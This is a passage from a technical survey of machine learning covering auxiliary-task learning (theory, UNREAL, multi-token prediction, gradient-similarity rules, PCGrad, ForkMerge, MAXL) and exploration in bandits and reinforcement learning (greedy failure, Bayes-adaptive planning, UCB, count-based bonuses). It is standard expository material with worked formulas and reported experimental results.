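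Even tasks with nearly the same true weights can interfere if their inputs differ. In simulations with q = 1, Wu and colleagues trained a main task with one of two auxiliary tasks, whose weights both pointed in almost the same direction as the main task's. The auxiliary task whose inputs varied along the same directions as the main task's inputs helped. The other task's inputs varied mostly along different directions, so its data contained little information about the weights that mattered for the main task. Training on it raised the main task's error unless the auxiliary task had many examples. The exact regression result leaves out this problem because its two tasks share the same inputs.

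### Help from gradient noise alone

The capacity argument applies to the minimum of the training loss, but a network that trains on noisy labels with a fixed step size never settles there. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) study a case where an auxiliary task lowers the error without moving the minimum.

In their model, a student network learns from labels produced by a teacher network of the same shape. Each network has a main output and an auxiliary output that read from the same hidden layer. The teacher's hidden weights are optimal for both tasks, so the auxiliary loss adds no bias. The student trains on a new example at every step, so it has no fixed dataset to overfit. The only remaining error comes from label noise, which keeps pushing the hidden weights away from the optimum. For small steps, this error is proportional to the step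 size times the noise variance.

For a linear network in which the main loss has weight 1 and the auxiliary loss has weight β, the long-run error relative to training on the main task alone is

error ratio = 1 − ρ² · β(1 − β) / (1 + β)

Here ρ is the correlation between the weights of the two heads, which stay fixed during training. The formula assumes that the two heads have the same overall size and that the two sets of labels are equally noisy. The ratio is lowest at β = √2 − 1 (about 0.41), whatever the correlation. At that β, the gain is largest, about 17%, when ρ is 1 or −1. It falls to about 4% when ρ = 0.5 and to nothing when ρ = 0. At β = 1 there is no gain for any ρ, and above that the auxiliary task increases the error.

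The case ρ = 1 shows where the gain comes from. The two outputs are then identical, and the network in effect receives two noisy copies of each label. Adding the losses has two effects:

effective step size = (1 + β) × original step size

effective noise variance = (1 + β²)/(1 + β)² × original variance

The error is proportional to the noise variance times the step size, so it changes by a factor of (1 + β²)/(1 + β). At β = 1, averaging the two labels halves the noise variance, but the step size doubles, so the error stays the same.

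The result changes if the designer holds the total weight at 1, so that the main loss has weight 1 − β. The error ratio becomes

1 − β − ρ² · β(1 − 2β)

| β | Main weight 1, ρ = 1 | Main weight 1, ρ = 0 | Main weight 1 − β, ρ = 1 | Main weight 1 − β, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

With identical outputs and equal weights, the error now halves, because the step size stays the same and the main task benefits fully from averaging the two labels. With unrelated outputs the error also falls, but only because the main task takes smaller steps. Lowering the step size and dropping the auxiliary task would give the same result. Below a correlation of about 0.58, the formula gives the lowest error when the main task has almost no weight, because it calculates the error after unlimited training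 and doesn't account for how slowly the network would get there.

The same objection applies in part to the 17% gain. The error is proportional to the step size, so making the step size 17% smaller would lower the error just as much, but slow learning. Many training runs also reduce the step size towards zero at the end, which removes most of this error with or without an auxiliary task.

Auxiliary labels help more when they are less noisy. If their noise has half the standard deviation of the main labels' noise, the best β rises to 1.24 and the largest gain to 38%. If it has twice the standard deviation, the best β is 0.12 and the largest gain is about 6%. Two auxiliary tasks that are unrelated to each other but equally related to the main one give twice the gain of either alone. With equal noise, however, the largest gain is still 17%, because two such tasks can each have a correlation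 of at most 0.71 with the main one.

Milanesio and colleagues also extended the theory to networks with nonlinear hidden units. The gain then depends on more than the correlation, but at equal weights of 1 the auxiliary task again makes no difference. For these networks, they solved the equations for the training dynamics from 900 combinations of teacher and starting point. Training reached the predicted error in 825 cases with an auxiliary weight of 0.41 and in 457 without an auxiliary task. This suggests that an auxiliary task can also keep a network from getting stuck at a poor solution. They describe the test as preliminary, and the theory does not explain the result.

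### Why these results do not settle the case of deep networks

The two 2026 analyses isolate different effects. In the regression, the auxiliary task reduces variance from a finite dataset, and the gain disappears as N grows. The teacher–student model has no finite dataset, and the gain lasts as long as the step size stays above zero. Training a deep network usually combines a limited dataset, noisy gradients and tasks with different optima, so neither formula gives the best task weight for it.

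Both analyses also leave out most of feature learning. The regression uses fixed features. The teacher–student theory includes training of the hidden layer, but the heads are fixed, the student has as many hidden units as the teacher, and the theory describes only small movements around the correct solution. Its inputs are unstructured random numbers, unlike images or text.

The capacity condition doesn't apply directly to Caruana's networks either. Caruana reports that networks trained on several tasks outperformed single-task networks even when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined. In a linear network with that much capacity and unique least-squares fits, training on several tasks would give no benefit at the optimum.

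One explanation is that large networks can fit their training data in many ways, and the choice among these fits can connect the tasks. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyse a simple linear network in which each input feature has one hidden weight that both tasks share. Let m_j and a_j be the overall weights that the main and auxiliary tasks give to feature j. Among all the solutions that fit both training sets exactly, the one with the smallest squared parameters also minimises

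2 · Σ √(m_j² + a_j²)

This penalty increases less when the main task starts using a feature that the auxiliary task already uses. If a_j = 1, raising m_j from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty. If a_j = 0, the same change adds 0.2, twenty times as much. Training therefore favours shared features, even though the network has enough capacity to fit each task separately. In simulations with 1,000 input features, of which only a few mattered, when the tasks used the same features, joint training gave lower error on new data than training on the main task alone.

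The same form of penalty applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Lippl and Lindsey use the smallest-parameter solution to approximate what gradient descent finds when it starts from small weights. This assumption is plausible, but researchers have proved it only in special cases.

A very wide network can share information between tasks only if training changes its features. In one standard theory of infinitely wide networks, the features stay essentially as they were at random initialisation. Each head then learns independently, so deleting the auxiliary data would not change the main predictions. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2021) proves that when ReLU networks are trained with weight decay, the penalty favours hidden units that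 serve several tasks, even at infinite width. The auxiliary data can therefore still affect the main predictions. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach in a deep network.

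## How are auxiliary tasks chosen and weighted, and how much do they help?

Auxiliary tasks can be especially useful when the main task rarely gives the network anything to learn from. In reinforcement learning, many agents adjust their policy in the direction

∇ log π(a) · (G − V)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, G is the return that followed and V is the return the agent expected. In a large maze, an agent may take thousands of steps before it finds a reward. Until then G and V are both about zero, so the gradient is too, and the layers that process the image learn almost nothing from it. An auxiliary task, such as predicting how the image will change, supplies a gradient at every step. By the time the agent finds its first reward, the shared layers may already distinguish walls from doorways. In terms of Baxter's bound, the agent then mainly has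 its head left to learn.

### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, tested this idea with an agent called UNREAL. They started from A3C, a leading method at the time, and added three losses:

L = L_A3C + λ_PC · L_PC + λ_RP · L_RP + λ_VR · L_VR

The first is for *pixel control*. The network learned which actions would most change the pixels in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid covering the centre of the screen. The agent never acted on these predictions, and learning them served only to train the shared layers.

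The second is for *reward prediction*, in which the network saw three frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training sequences ended in a reward, however rare rewards were in the game. This skewed sampling would bias an estimate of future reward, but it does no harm here because the agent does not use these predictions to choose actions.

The third, *value replay*, repeats the agent's ordinary training of V on its 2,000 most recent steps.

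On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game with mazes, fruit to collect and laser tag, UNREAL's mean score was 87% of a human expert's, compared with 54% for A3C. Its median was 92%, compared with 45%. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps. Each auxiliary task helped on its own, and all three together worked best. These scores come from the best three runs in a search over training settings, but UNREAL also did better across the search as a whole.

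Part of UNREAL's gain over A3C may come from extra training rather than from the different objective. All three of its additions reuse stored experience, so UNREAL trains more per step of play than A3C does, and one of them, value replay, is not a new task.

A comparison on three maze levels shows more clearly that the choice of task matters. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, which worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C, even with a tuned weight. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reconstruction made the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

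### Self-prediction

Many later agents predict their own features instead of pixels. Schwarzer and colleagues introduced a well-known version, SPR, in 2020. An encoder turns each observation into a list of features z(t). A second network takes z(t) and the next k actions and predicts the features k steps later. The auxiliary loss is

Σ over k of ‖ẑ(t+k) − z̄(t+k)‖²

where ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is what a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the later observation, with both scaled to length one. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, SPR had a median score of 41.5% of human performance, compared with about 27% for the best earlier method.

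An encoder can trivially minimise this loss by giving every image the same features, which makes future features perfectly predictable. In a 2022 analysis of linear networks, Tang and colleagues proved that training avoids this collapse if the predictor adapts quickly and no gradient flows through the target z̄.

In 2024, Voelcker and colleagues found, both in linear theory and in experiments with deep networks, that self-prediction worked better than reconstruction as an addition to reward-based learning, while reconstruction could give more useful features when used alone. This fits the UNREAL result, in which adding reconstruction to reward-based learning lowered the final scores.

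### Multi-token prediction in language models

Language models usually learn to predict the next token. Multi-token prediction adds heads that use the same features to predict tokens further ahead:

L = −Σ over t of [ log p₁(x(t+1)) + λ · Σ from k = 2 to n of log p_k(x(t+k)) ]

Here x(t) is the token at position t, and p_k is the probability that head k gives to the correct token k places ahead. After training, developers can discard the extra heads or use them to generate text faster. In this case every token already supplies a gradient for the main task, so any gain must come from how the extra targets change the features.

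In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on computer code and found that the effect of predicting several tokens at once depended on model size. It made the small models worse at programming problems and the large ones better. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than a next-token model of the same size on one benchmark, HumanEval, and 17% more on another. Among 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text, the one that predicted two tokens did about as well as the next-token baseline on multiple-choice tests, and the one that predicted four did worse.

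DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, to predict one extra token. In a preliminary test on a model with about 229 billion parameters, the extra loss raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%, and prediction of held-out text hardly changed. For the final model, DeepSeek lowered the auxiliary weight from 0.3 to 0.1 about two thirds of the way through training.

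Work from 2025 supports the claim that the benefit of multi-token prediction depends on model size, but makes that benefit look less general. Aynetdinov and Akbik found that small models struggle with multi-token prediction, and do better if training starts with the next token and gradually adds later ones. In models with 340 million to 7 billion parameters, Zuhri and colleagues found that multi-token prediction gave inconsistent gains on standard language benchmarks. They argue that predicting exact tokens several places ahead is too hard to be a good auxiliary task. An easier task, ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, worked better overall.

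Limited capacity may explain why performance drops in small models. In the linear theory, two tasks interfere through the shared layer only when that layer is narrow. Similarly, a small language model has less room for features that help predict only the distant tokens. This explanation rests on an analogy and has not been tested.

### The gradient-similarity rule

The designers of these systems chose the tasks by judgement and the weights mostly by trial and error. A fixed weight cannot adapt if a task helps early in training but does harm later. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rule for deciding at every step whether to use the auxiliary task.

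Let g_m and g_a be the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses with respect to the shared parameters. A small step of size α along their sum changes the main loss by about

−α · (‖g_m‖² + g_m · g_a)

The auxiliary gradient therefore speeds up the immediate fall in the main loss if g_m · g_a is positive, and slows or reverses it if g_m · g_a is negative. The rule checks this with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

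cos = g_m · g_a / (‖g_m‖ · ‖g_a‖)

If the cosine is zero or more, the shared parameters move along g_m + g_a. If it is negative, they move along g_m alone. The auxiliary head keeps learning in both cases. A weighted version multiplies g_a by the cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative.

For example, take two shared parameters x and y, with main loss x² + y² and auxiliary loss (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The main minimum is at (0, 0) and the auxiliary one at (1, 1). A step of size 0.1 from two different points gives:

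| Start | Main loss at start | Cosine | After g_m only | After g_m + g_a | The rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5.00 | 0.89 | 3.20 | 2.60 | g_m + g_a |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.29 | −0.81 | 0.19 | 0.35 | g_m only |

The cosine is negative inside the circle whose diameter is the line between the two minima, and positive outside it. The rule therefore uses both gradients outside the circle and only the main one inside it, so training ends at (0, 0). Always adding the gradients would lead to (0.5, 0.5), where the main loss is 0.5.

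The gain at (2, 1) comes entirely from a longer step. A step of the same length along g_m alone would have lowered the main loss to 2.57. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an auxiliary gradient with a cosine of 1 only raises the learning rate. They say most of the benefit comes from gradients that only partly agree with the main gradient, because these can help the network learn features that the main task will need later.

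### What the convergence proof guarantees

Write u for the update direction under the weighted rule. Then

u · g_m = ‖g_m‖² + max(0, cos) · (g_a · g_m) ≥ ‖g_m‖²

The second term is never negative, so every sufficiently small step lowers the main loss until g_m is zero. Du and colleagues use this to prove that training converges to a critical point of the main loss, where its slope is zero. The same argument works for the unweighted rule.

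The proof does not guarantee faster training. In one of the paper's examples, the auxiliary loss pulls the parameters onto a nearly flat part of the main loss. Each step still lowers the main loss, but progress becomes very slow. The proof also covers only the training loss and assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

In the experiments, the rule mostly limited harm. One test used pairs of ImageNet classes, where the main task was to recognise one class and the auxiliary task was to recognise the other. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two kinds of boat, than for dissimilar pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, where it was mostly negative. For a dissimilar pair, training on the plain sum of the two losses lowered accuracy. The rule eventually recovered the accuracy of single-task training, but it did not block the harmful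 task until about step 15,000.

In another test, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits after a rotation. The table shows the percentage of errors on new images:

| Rotation | Main task only | Plain sum | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| 45° | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.10 |
| 90° | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.26 |
| 135° | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
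| 180° | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.21 |

The rule always beat the plain sum. It also beat single-task training at 0° and 45°, but by less than the variation between runs, and did somewhat worse than single-task training at 90° and 135°.

The largest gain came from a reinforcement learning task in which an agent learned partly by imitating a teacher. The teacher had trained in grid worlds with rewards of 5 and 10 points, and the researchers then removed the 10-point rewards. After 10,000 steps, agents trained on reward alone and agents that simply added the imitation loss both averaged slightly more than 1 point, while agents that used the rule averaged about 3. But when the teacher was perfect for the new task, simple addition worked better, because noise in the gradients caused the rule to discard helpful imitation gradients.

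### Can training gradients detect a benefit on new data?

The rule measures whether an auxiliary task helps to lower the main training loss, but the purpose of regularisation is to stop that loss from falling too far. Suppose training minimises L_m + λL_a. Where it settles, the gradients with respect to the shared parameters must cancel:

g_m = −λ · g_a

Unless both gradients are zero, their cosine is then −1. The rule would therefore drop the auxiliary task at the point where gradient descent on the weighted sum would stop.

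This can remove the whole benefit. In the earlier example of estimating one number, the penalty's gradient opposes the main gradient whenever the estimate t lies between zero and the measurement x. Training under the rule would therefore end at t = x, with no reduction in error. In the previous section's linear regression, the rule would also lead back to the main task's own least-squares fit and lose the gain from sharing.

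A deep network's loss has many minimums, so the rule can still help by leading training to a better one. But it cannot preserve a benefit that depends on a compromise between the two losses. Du and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, noting that regularisation must at some point stop the model from lowering the training loss.

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other images. Starting from the same partly trained network, they took single steps with different auxiliary gradients and measured the change in accuracy on held-out images. The cosine was only weakly related to this change, and some of the largest drops in accuracy came from auxiliary gradients that agreed closely with the main task's gradient. When they replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay, they again found that conflicting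 gradients could improve held-out accuracy.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) reached a similar result over complete training runs. They trained three image-classification tasks with many sets of auxiliary tasks. Runs with more gradient conflict tended to do worse on several measures of optimisation, but conflict had little or no correlation with test accuracy. For one task, recognising kinds of fish, the set with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

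They also found that single-task and multi-task networks with the same training loss already differed in test accuracy after a few passes through the data. A failure to minimise the loss late in training therefore cannot be the main cause of the difference. None of the measures they examined could explain why joint training helped some tasks and hurt others.

### Gradient surgery

Other methods change conflicting gradients instead of dropping one. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

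g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

It does the same for g₂ and adds the results. At (0.5, 0.2) in the two-parameter example, a PCGrad step lowers the main loss from 0.29 to 0.28 and the auxiliary loss from 0.89 to 0.79. A step along the main gradient alone would lower the main loss to 0.19. PCGrad is therefore a compromise for designers who care about all the tasks. Much of the research on gradient surgery uses average performance as its outer objective.

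Even by that measure, PCGrad and similar methods may be unnecessary. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a plain sum of the losses on three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. None consistently beat the plain sum when it was combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation.

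The plain sum was also much faster, because it needs only one gradient calculation per step. On a dataset of faces with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues propose that gradient surgery works partly as regularisation. When they removed weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the specialised methods delayed overfitting much as a ridge penalty did. Training on the plain sum of the task losses could match them if it was stopped earlier. PCGrad can also stop before it minimises the sum, because with two tasks it stops wherever their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. So if an earlier comparison used a poorly regularised sum, weight decay could have given the same gain as gradient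 surgery.

Kurin and colleagues do not rule out that the plain sum does worse in other settings, and they gave every task the same weight. A separate 2022 study, summarised in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), found that specialised methods did no better than a sum with carefully tuned weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) identifies high memory use as the main bottleneck for gradient-based methods. But weights are also hard to tune, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good ones efficiently as a major open problem. It also notes that a weighted sum cannot reach every possible trade-off between tasks.

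Researchers continue to develop gradient surgery. *GCond* (2025) averages gradients over several batches before resolving conflicts, which should reduce noise, and reports ImageNet accuracy 4.5% higher than its baselines. *GTA* (2025) applies a rule like Du and colleagues' to language models that learn from both worked examples and rewards, keeping only the reward-based loss when the gradients conflict. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) still treats a negative cosine as evidence of harmful interference. Given Mueller and colleagues' results, a negative cosine alone is weak evidence that an auxiliary task will lower test accuracy.

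### Choosing the weight by held-out performance

Auxiliary tasks often harm performance on the main task in deep networks, an effect called *negative transfer*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained on 30 pairs of DomainNet tasks with equal weights, and the auxiliary task lowered accuracy on the main one in 23 of them. They distinguish weak negative transfer, which a better weight can avoid, from strong negative transfer, which occurs at every positive weight. The strong form cannot occur in the linear regression of the previous section, where a small enough weight always lowers the expected error. In their experiments, strong negative transfer occurred when the main task was to recognise quick line drawings and the auxiliary data were other kinds of image.

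Their method, ForkMerge, sets the weight by held-out accuracy instead of training gradients. It copies the network and trains one copy on the main task and the other on both tasks. After a fixed number of steps, it combines their parameters:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_main + λ · θ_both

It chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the highest held-out accuracy, copies the combined network and repeats the process. If the auxiliary task does not help, the search can choose λ = 0. The table shows accuracy in per cent on DomainNet:

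| Method | Average of six tasks | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 69.8 | 73.0 |
| Equal weights | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Gradient-similarity rule | 62.3 | 56.6 |
| PCGrad | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Joint training, then main task only | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| ForkMerge | 71.1 | 73.0 |

The gradient-similarity rule reduced the damage on line drawings but did slightly worse than equal weights on average. ForkMerge avoided the damage, although its average gain over single-task training was only 1.3 points. A much simpler method, training on all the tasks together and then continuing on the main task alone, achieved nearly half of that gain.

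### Auxiliary tasks learned by an outer loop

An algorithm can also generate the auxiliary task. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), Liu, Davison and Johns introduce MAXL, which splits every class in an image-classification problem into subclasses. A label network assigns each image to a subclass, and a second network learns to predict both the class and the subclass.

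The two networks take turns to learn. The classifier first trains on both sets of labels. The method then calculates where one more step would take the classifier's parameters:

θ⁺ = θ − α · (g_m + g_a(φ))

The label network adjusts φ to lower the main loss at θ⁺, which requires a gradient through the training step (a form of meta-gradient). An extra loss term encourages it to use all the subclasses, because otherwise it tends to give every image the same label.

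For a small step, the main loss at θ⁺ is approximately

L_m(θ) − α‖g_m‖² − α · g_m · g_a(φ)

Only the last term depends on the labels, so MAXL in effect searches for labels whose gradient agrees with the main gradient. This is consistent with the team's measurements, in which the cosine between the two gradients stayed high throughout training. MAXL measures the main loss on training data, so its outer loop does not directly reward better performance on new images. In the team's tests, using held-out data instead worked less well.

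MAXL nevertheless improved test accuracy on all six datasets in the main comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the best of four settings for the number of subclasses:

| Dataset | Single task | MAXL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.57 | 99.71 |
| SVHN | 94.05 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.77 | 93.49 |
| ImageNet (reduced images) | 46.67 | 47.02 |
| CINIC-10 | 85.12 | 85.83 |
| UCF-101 | 53.15 | 55.39 |

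Most of the gains are below one percentage point, and choosing the best of four settings makes them look slightly larger. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, MAXL's labels worked better than random ones and about as well as subclasses defined by people. Most of the invented subclasses had no obvious meaning, and they changed when the team retrained the networks. The method helped only marginally when the task was to label every pixel of an image.

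*Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (Goldfeder, So and Lipson, 2025) avoids computing the gradient through the training step. An agent chooses a subclass for each image in a batch of 100, and the classifier trains on the labelled batch. The lower the classifier's main loss is afterwards on another 256 training images, the higher the agent's reward. After each pass in which the agent learns, the classifier is reset to its state before that pass, then trains for one pass with the agent's labels fixed.

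They tested the method on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes grouped into 20. Training on the 20 groups alone gave 71.9% accuracy. Adding the original 100 classes as an auxiliary task raised accuracy to 75.5%, while MAXL's labels gave 76.0% and the agent's labels 76.2%. Surprisingly, the invented labels did as well as the original classes, which contain information that the 20 groups lack.

Each method was then also used to set a weight for every image's auxiliary loss, from 1/32 to 32. Accuracy rose to 81.3% for MAXL and 80.9% for the agent, so setting the weights added about as much as the auxiliary labels had. The gains were smaller on the other two datasets, with a total improvement of about 1.5 percentage points on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

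## Why should an agent be paid for reducing its own uncertainty?

Penalties, shorter horizons and auxiliary tasks help a learner learn more from the data it has. An agent that learns by acting also affects which data it collects, so it may never find out that an action it neglects is better than the one it prefers.

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines at each of ten steps. The safe machine always pays 0.5. The other machine is new, and has a 0.3 probability of paying 1 every time and a 0.7 probability of never paying. Its expected payment is 0.3 per play, so an agent that maximises expected reward at each step plays the safe machine ten times and earns 5.

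A single trial would show which kind of machine the new one is. If it pays, the agent can earn 1 at all ten steps. If not, the agent loses one step and earns 0.5 at the other nine. The expected total is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.15

The trial costs 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in expected immediate reward. In return, the agent has a 0.3 chance of earning an extra 0.5 at every later step. With k later steps, the correct bonus for the first trial is therefore

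0.3 × 0.5 × k = 0.15k

The bonus is 1.35 at the first of ten steps, far more than the reward the agent expects to lose by trying the new machine. With only one step left after the trial, the bonus is 0.15, which is too little to justify the trial, and at the last step it is zero. The bonus must also stop after the first trial, when the agent has nothing left to learn. If every play of the new machine earned a bonus of 1.35, the agent would keep playing it even after seeing it fail, and the agent's expected total reward would fall to 3.

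If the game never ends and the agent discounts later rewards by γ, the bonus becomes 0.15 · γ/(1 − γ), which is 1.35 for γ = 0.9 but 0.15 for γ = 0.5. A lower γ shortens the planning horizon, which can protect the agent from errors in its model but also makes exploration look less worthwhile.

### When greedy choices fail

A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best on the data so far. With the two machines from the first section, which pay with probability 0.4 and 0.6, such an agent has at least a 16% chance of playing the worse one forever. Each of those plays earns 0.2 less on average than playing the better machine, so the expected regret grows by at least 32 for every thousand plays. Regret that grows in proportion to time is called linear regret, and researchers count it as failure. A successful learner's average regret per play falls towards zero.

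*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the failure to partial feedback, not to data arriving one step at a time. If the agent could also see what the other machine would have paid, it would soon correct its mistake.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, when the set of possible reward models is finite, a greedy agent that starts with one sample of each action succeeds if and only if the true model has no *decoy*. A decoy is a model whose highest-ranked action is not really the best one but gives exactly the reward the model predicts. An agent that believes a decoy keeps taking that action, sees the rewards it expects and has no reason to try another. If a decoy exists, the agent has some chance of getting stuck this way forever, so its expected regret grows linearly with time.

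For example, suppose the agent knows that the two machines' payout rates add up to 1. If it learns that one machine pays 40% of the time, it also knows that the other pays 60%, so neither machine can be a decoy. But almost any sensible algorithm succeeds on problems without decoys, so a greedy agent does well only when the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy agents fail on almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, although the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

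Greedy agents can do better when their situations vary enough to produce useful data without deliberate exploration, or when there are very many machines. In the second case, the agent leaves a machine when its average reward falls, and is likely to find a good one whose average stays high. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) calls this free exploration.

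### Treating knowledge as part of the state

In principle, an agent can plan its own learning and needs no bonus. The *Bayes-adaptive decision process* describes this as an ordinary planning problem. The agent starts with a prior over the environments M it might be in. A state of the process is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's physical situation and h is the history of everything it has observed. Bayes' rule turns the history into current beliefs p(M | h), which define the rest of the process:

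Reward: the expected reward for action a in situation s, averaged over p(M | h)

Transition: from (s, h) to (s′, h′), where h′ adds the new observation to h, with the probability that p(M | h) gives to that observation

A policy for this process chooses actions based on everything seen so far, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected return, including the rewards it earns while it learns. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who does not know how slippery the track is. The driver first brakes a few times to find out, which loses time at the start.

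In the slot-machine example, only the agent's knowledge changes. Let U(k) be the best expected total with k steps left and the new machine untried, with U(0) = 0. The agent can play the safe machine and decide again later, or try the new one now:

U(k) = max( 0.5 + U(k − 1), 0.3k + 0.7 × 0.5 × (k − 1) )

With ten steps left, waiting gives 6.0 and trying now gives 6.15, so the agent explores at once. It needs no bonus because the calculation already includes how it will use the result.

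*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) uses a similar example to show what ordinary learning algorithms leave out. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step. It can move to a nearby bush, which has a 0.1 probability of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Each move gives a reward of -5, and the discount factor is 0.95. A caterpillar that treats its beliefs as fixed compares only staying on the weed, which is worth 420, with moving to the bush for good, which is worth 280, so it stays. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar also considers moving to the bush and returning if there is no food, a plan worth 600.

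Many standard algorithms choose roughly as the first caterpillar does. They update their estimates after each observation, but when they evaluate an action, they don't count the benefit of being able to change course later. Lidayan and colleagues argue that this omission is why bonuses for gathering information are so common.

Bayes-optimal behaviour does not always lead to the best policy for the actual environment. With a discount factor below about 0.815, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on the weed, so the caterpillar never finds out whether the bush is better. In an earlier version of the paper, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note that algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy may therefore explore too much.

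The main obstacle to Bayes-optimal planning is the number of possible histories. With ten slot machines, 100 plays can produce about 5 × 10²¹ different tables of wins and losses. The Gittins index avoids this problem for simple bandits by giving each machine a score that does not depend on the others. But Kolter and Ng (2009) note in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that the index does not extend to problems with many states. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common alternative, in which the agent holds its beliefs fixed while planning and updates them as it acts. This takes much less computation but ignores the value of learning, so a bonus is added to approximate that value.

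### Upper confidence bounds

One simple approximation is to judge each action by the highest value that is still plausible. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe the method for slot machines. The agent computes a confidence interval for each machine's average payment and plays the machine whose interval reaches highest. For payments between 0 and 1, a standard interval gives the score

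average payment + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of plays and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, a machine that has averaged 0.5 over 1,000 plays scores 0.54. One that has averaged 0.3 over ten plays scores 0.73, so the agent plays it again. If its average stays at 0.3, the agent gives it up after about 32 plays.

A machine can have the highest score because it is good or because the agent knows little about it. In the first case, playing it earns a high reward. In the second, the agent learns more about the machine, and the machine's score falls if it is poor.

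A fixed δ still leaves a chance that the agent abandons the best machine for good. In 2002, Auer and colleagues proposed UCB, a widely used version with a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays so far. The bonus of a neglected machine grows slowly, so the agent eventually returns to it. The agent's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time.

### Bonuses based on counts

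In a problem with many states, an agent may have to pass through other states before it can try an action it knows little about. A bonus for trying such actions can encourage it to do so if the agent includes the bonus in the reward it plans with. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies Sutton's Dyna-Q+ (1991) as the first method to do this. Its bonus grew with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action.

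Strehl and Littman use the number of times n(s, a) that the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent acts on the values Q that solve

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T̂(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

where R̂ and T̂ are the average rewards and transition frequencies observed so far. If β is large enough, Q is unlikely ever to fall below the true value of any action. The agent's plan then either is nearly as good as it looks, and so close to optimal, or has a fair chance of reaching actions with few observations. The second case can happen only a limited number of times, because every visit adds an observation.

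Strehl and Littman use this argument to prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value on all but about

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where |S| and |A| are again the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is much better than getting stuck forever, but the numbers are large. With 10 states, 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of one tenth of the highest possible value, the formula gives 200 million steps.

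Kolter and Ng use a bonus that shrinks much faster:

β / (1 + n(s, a))

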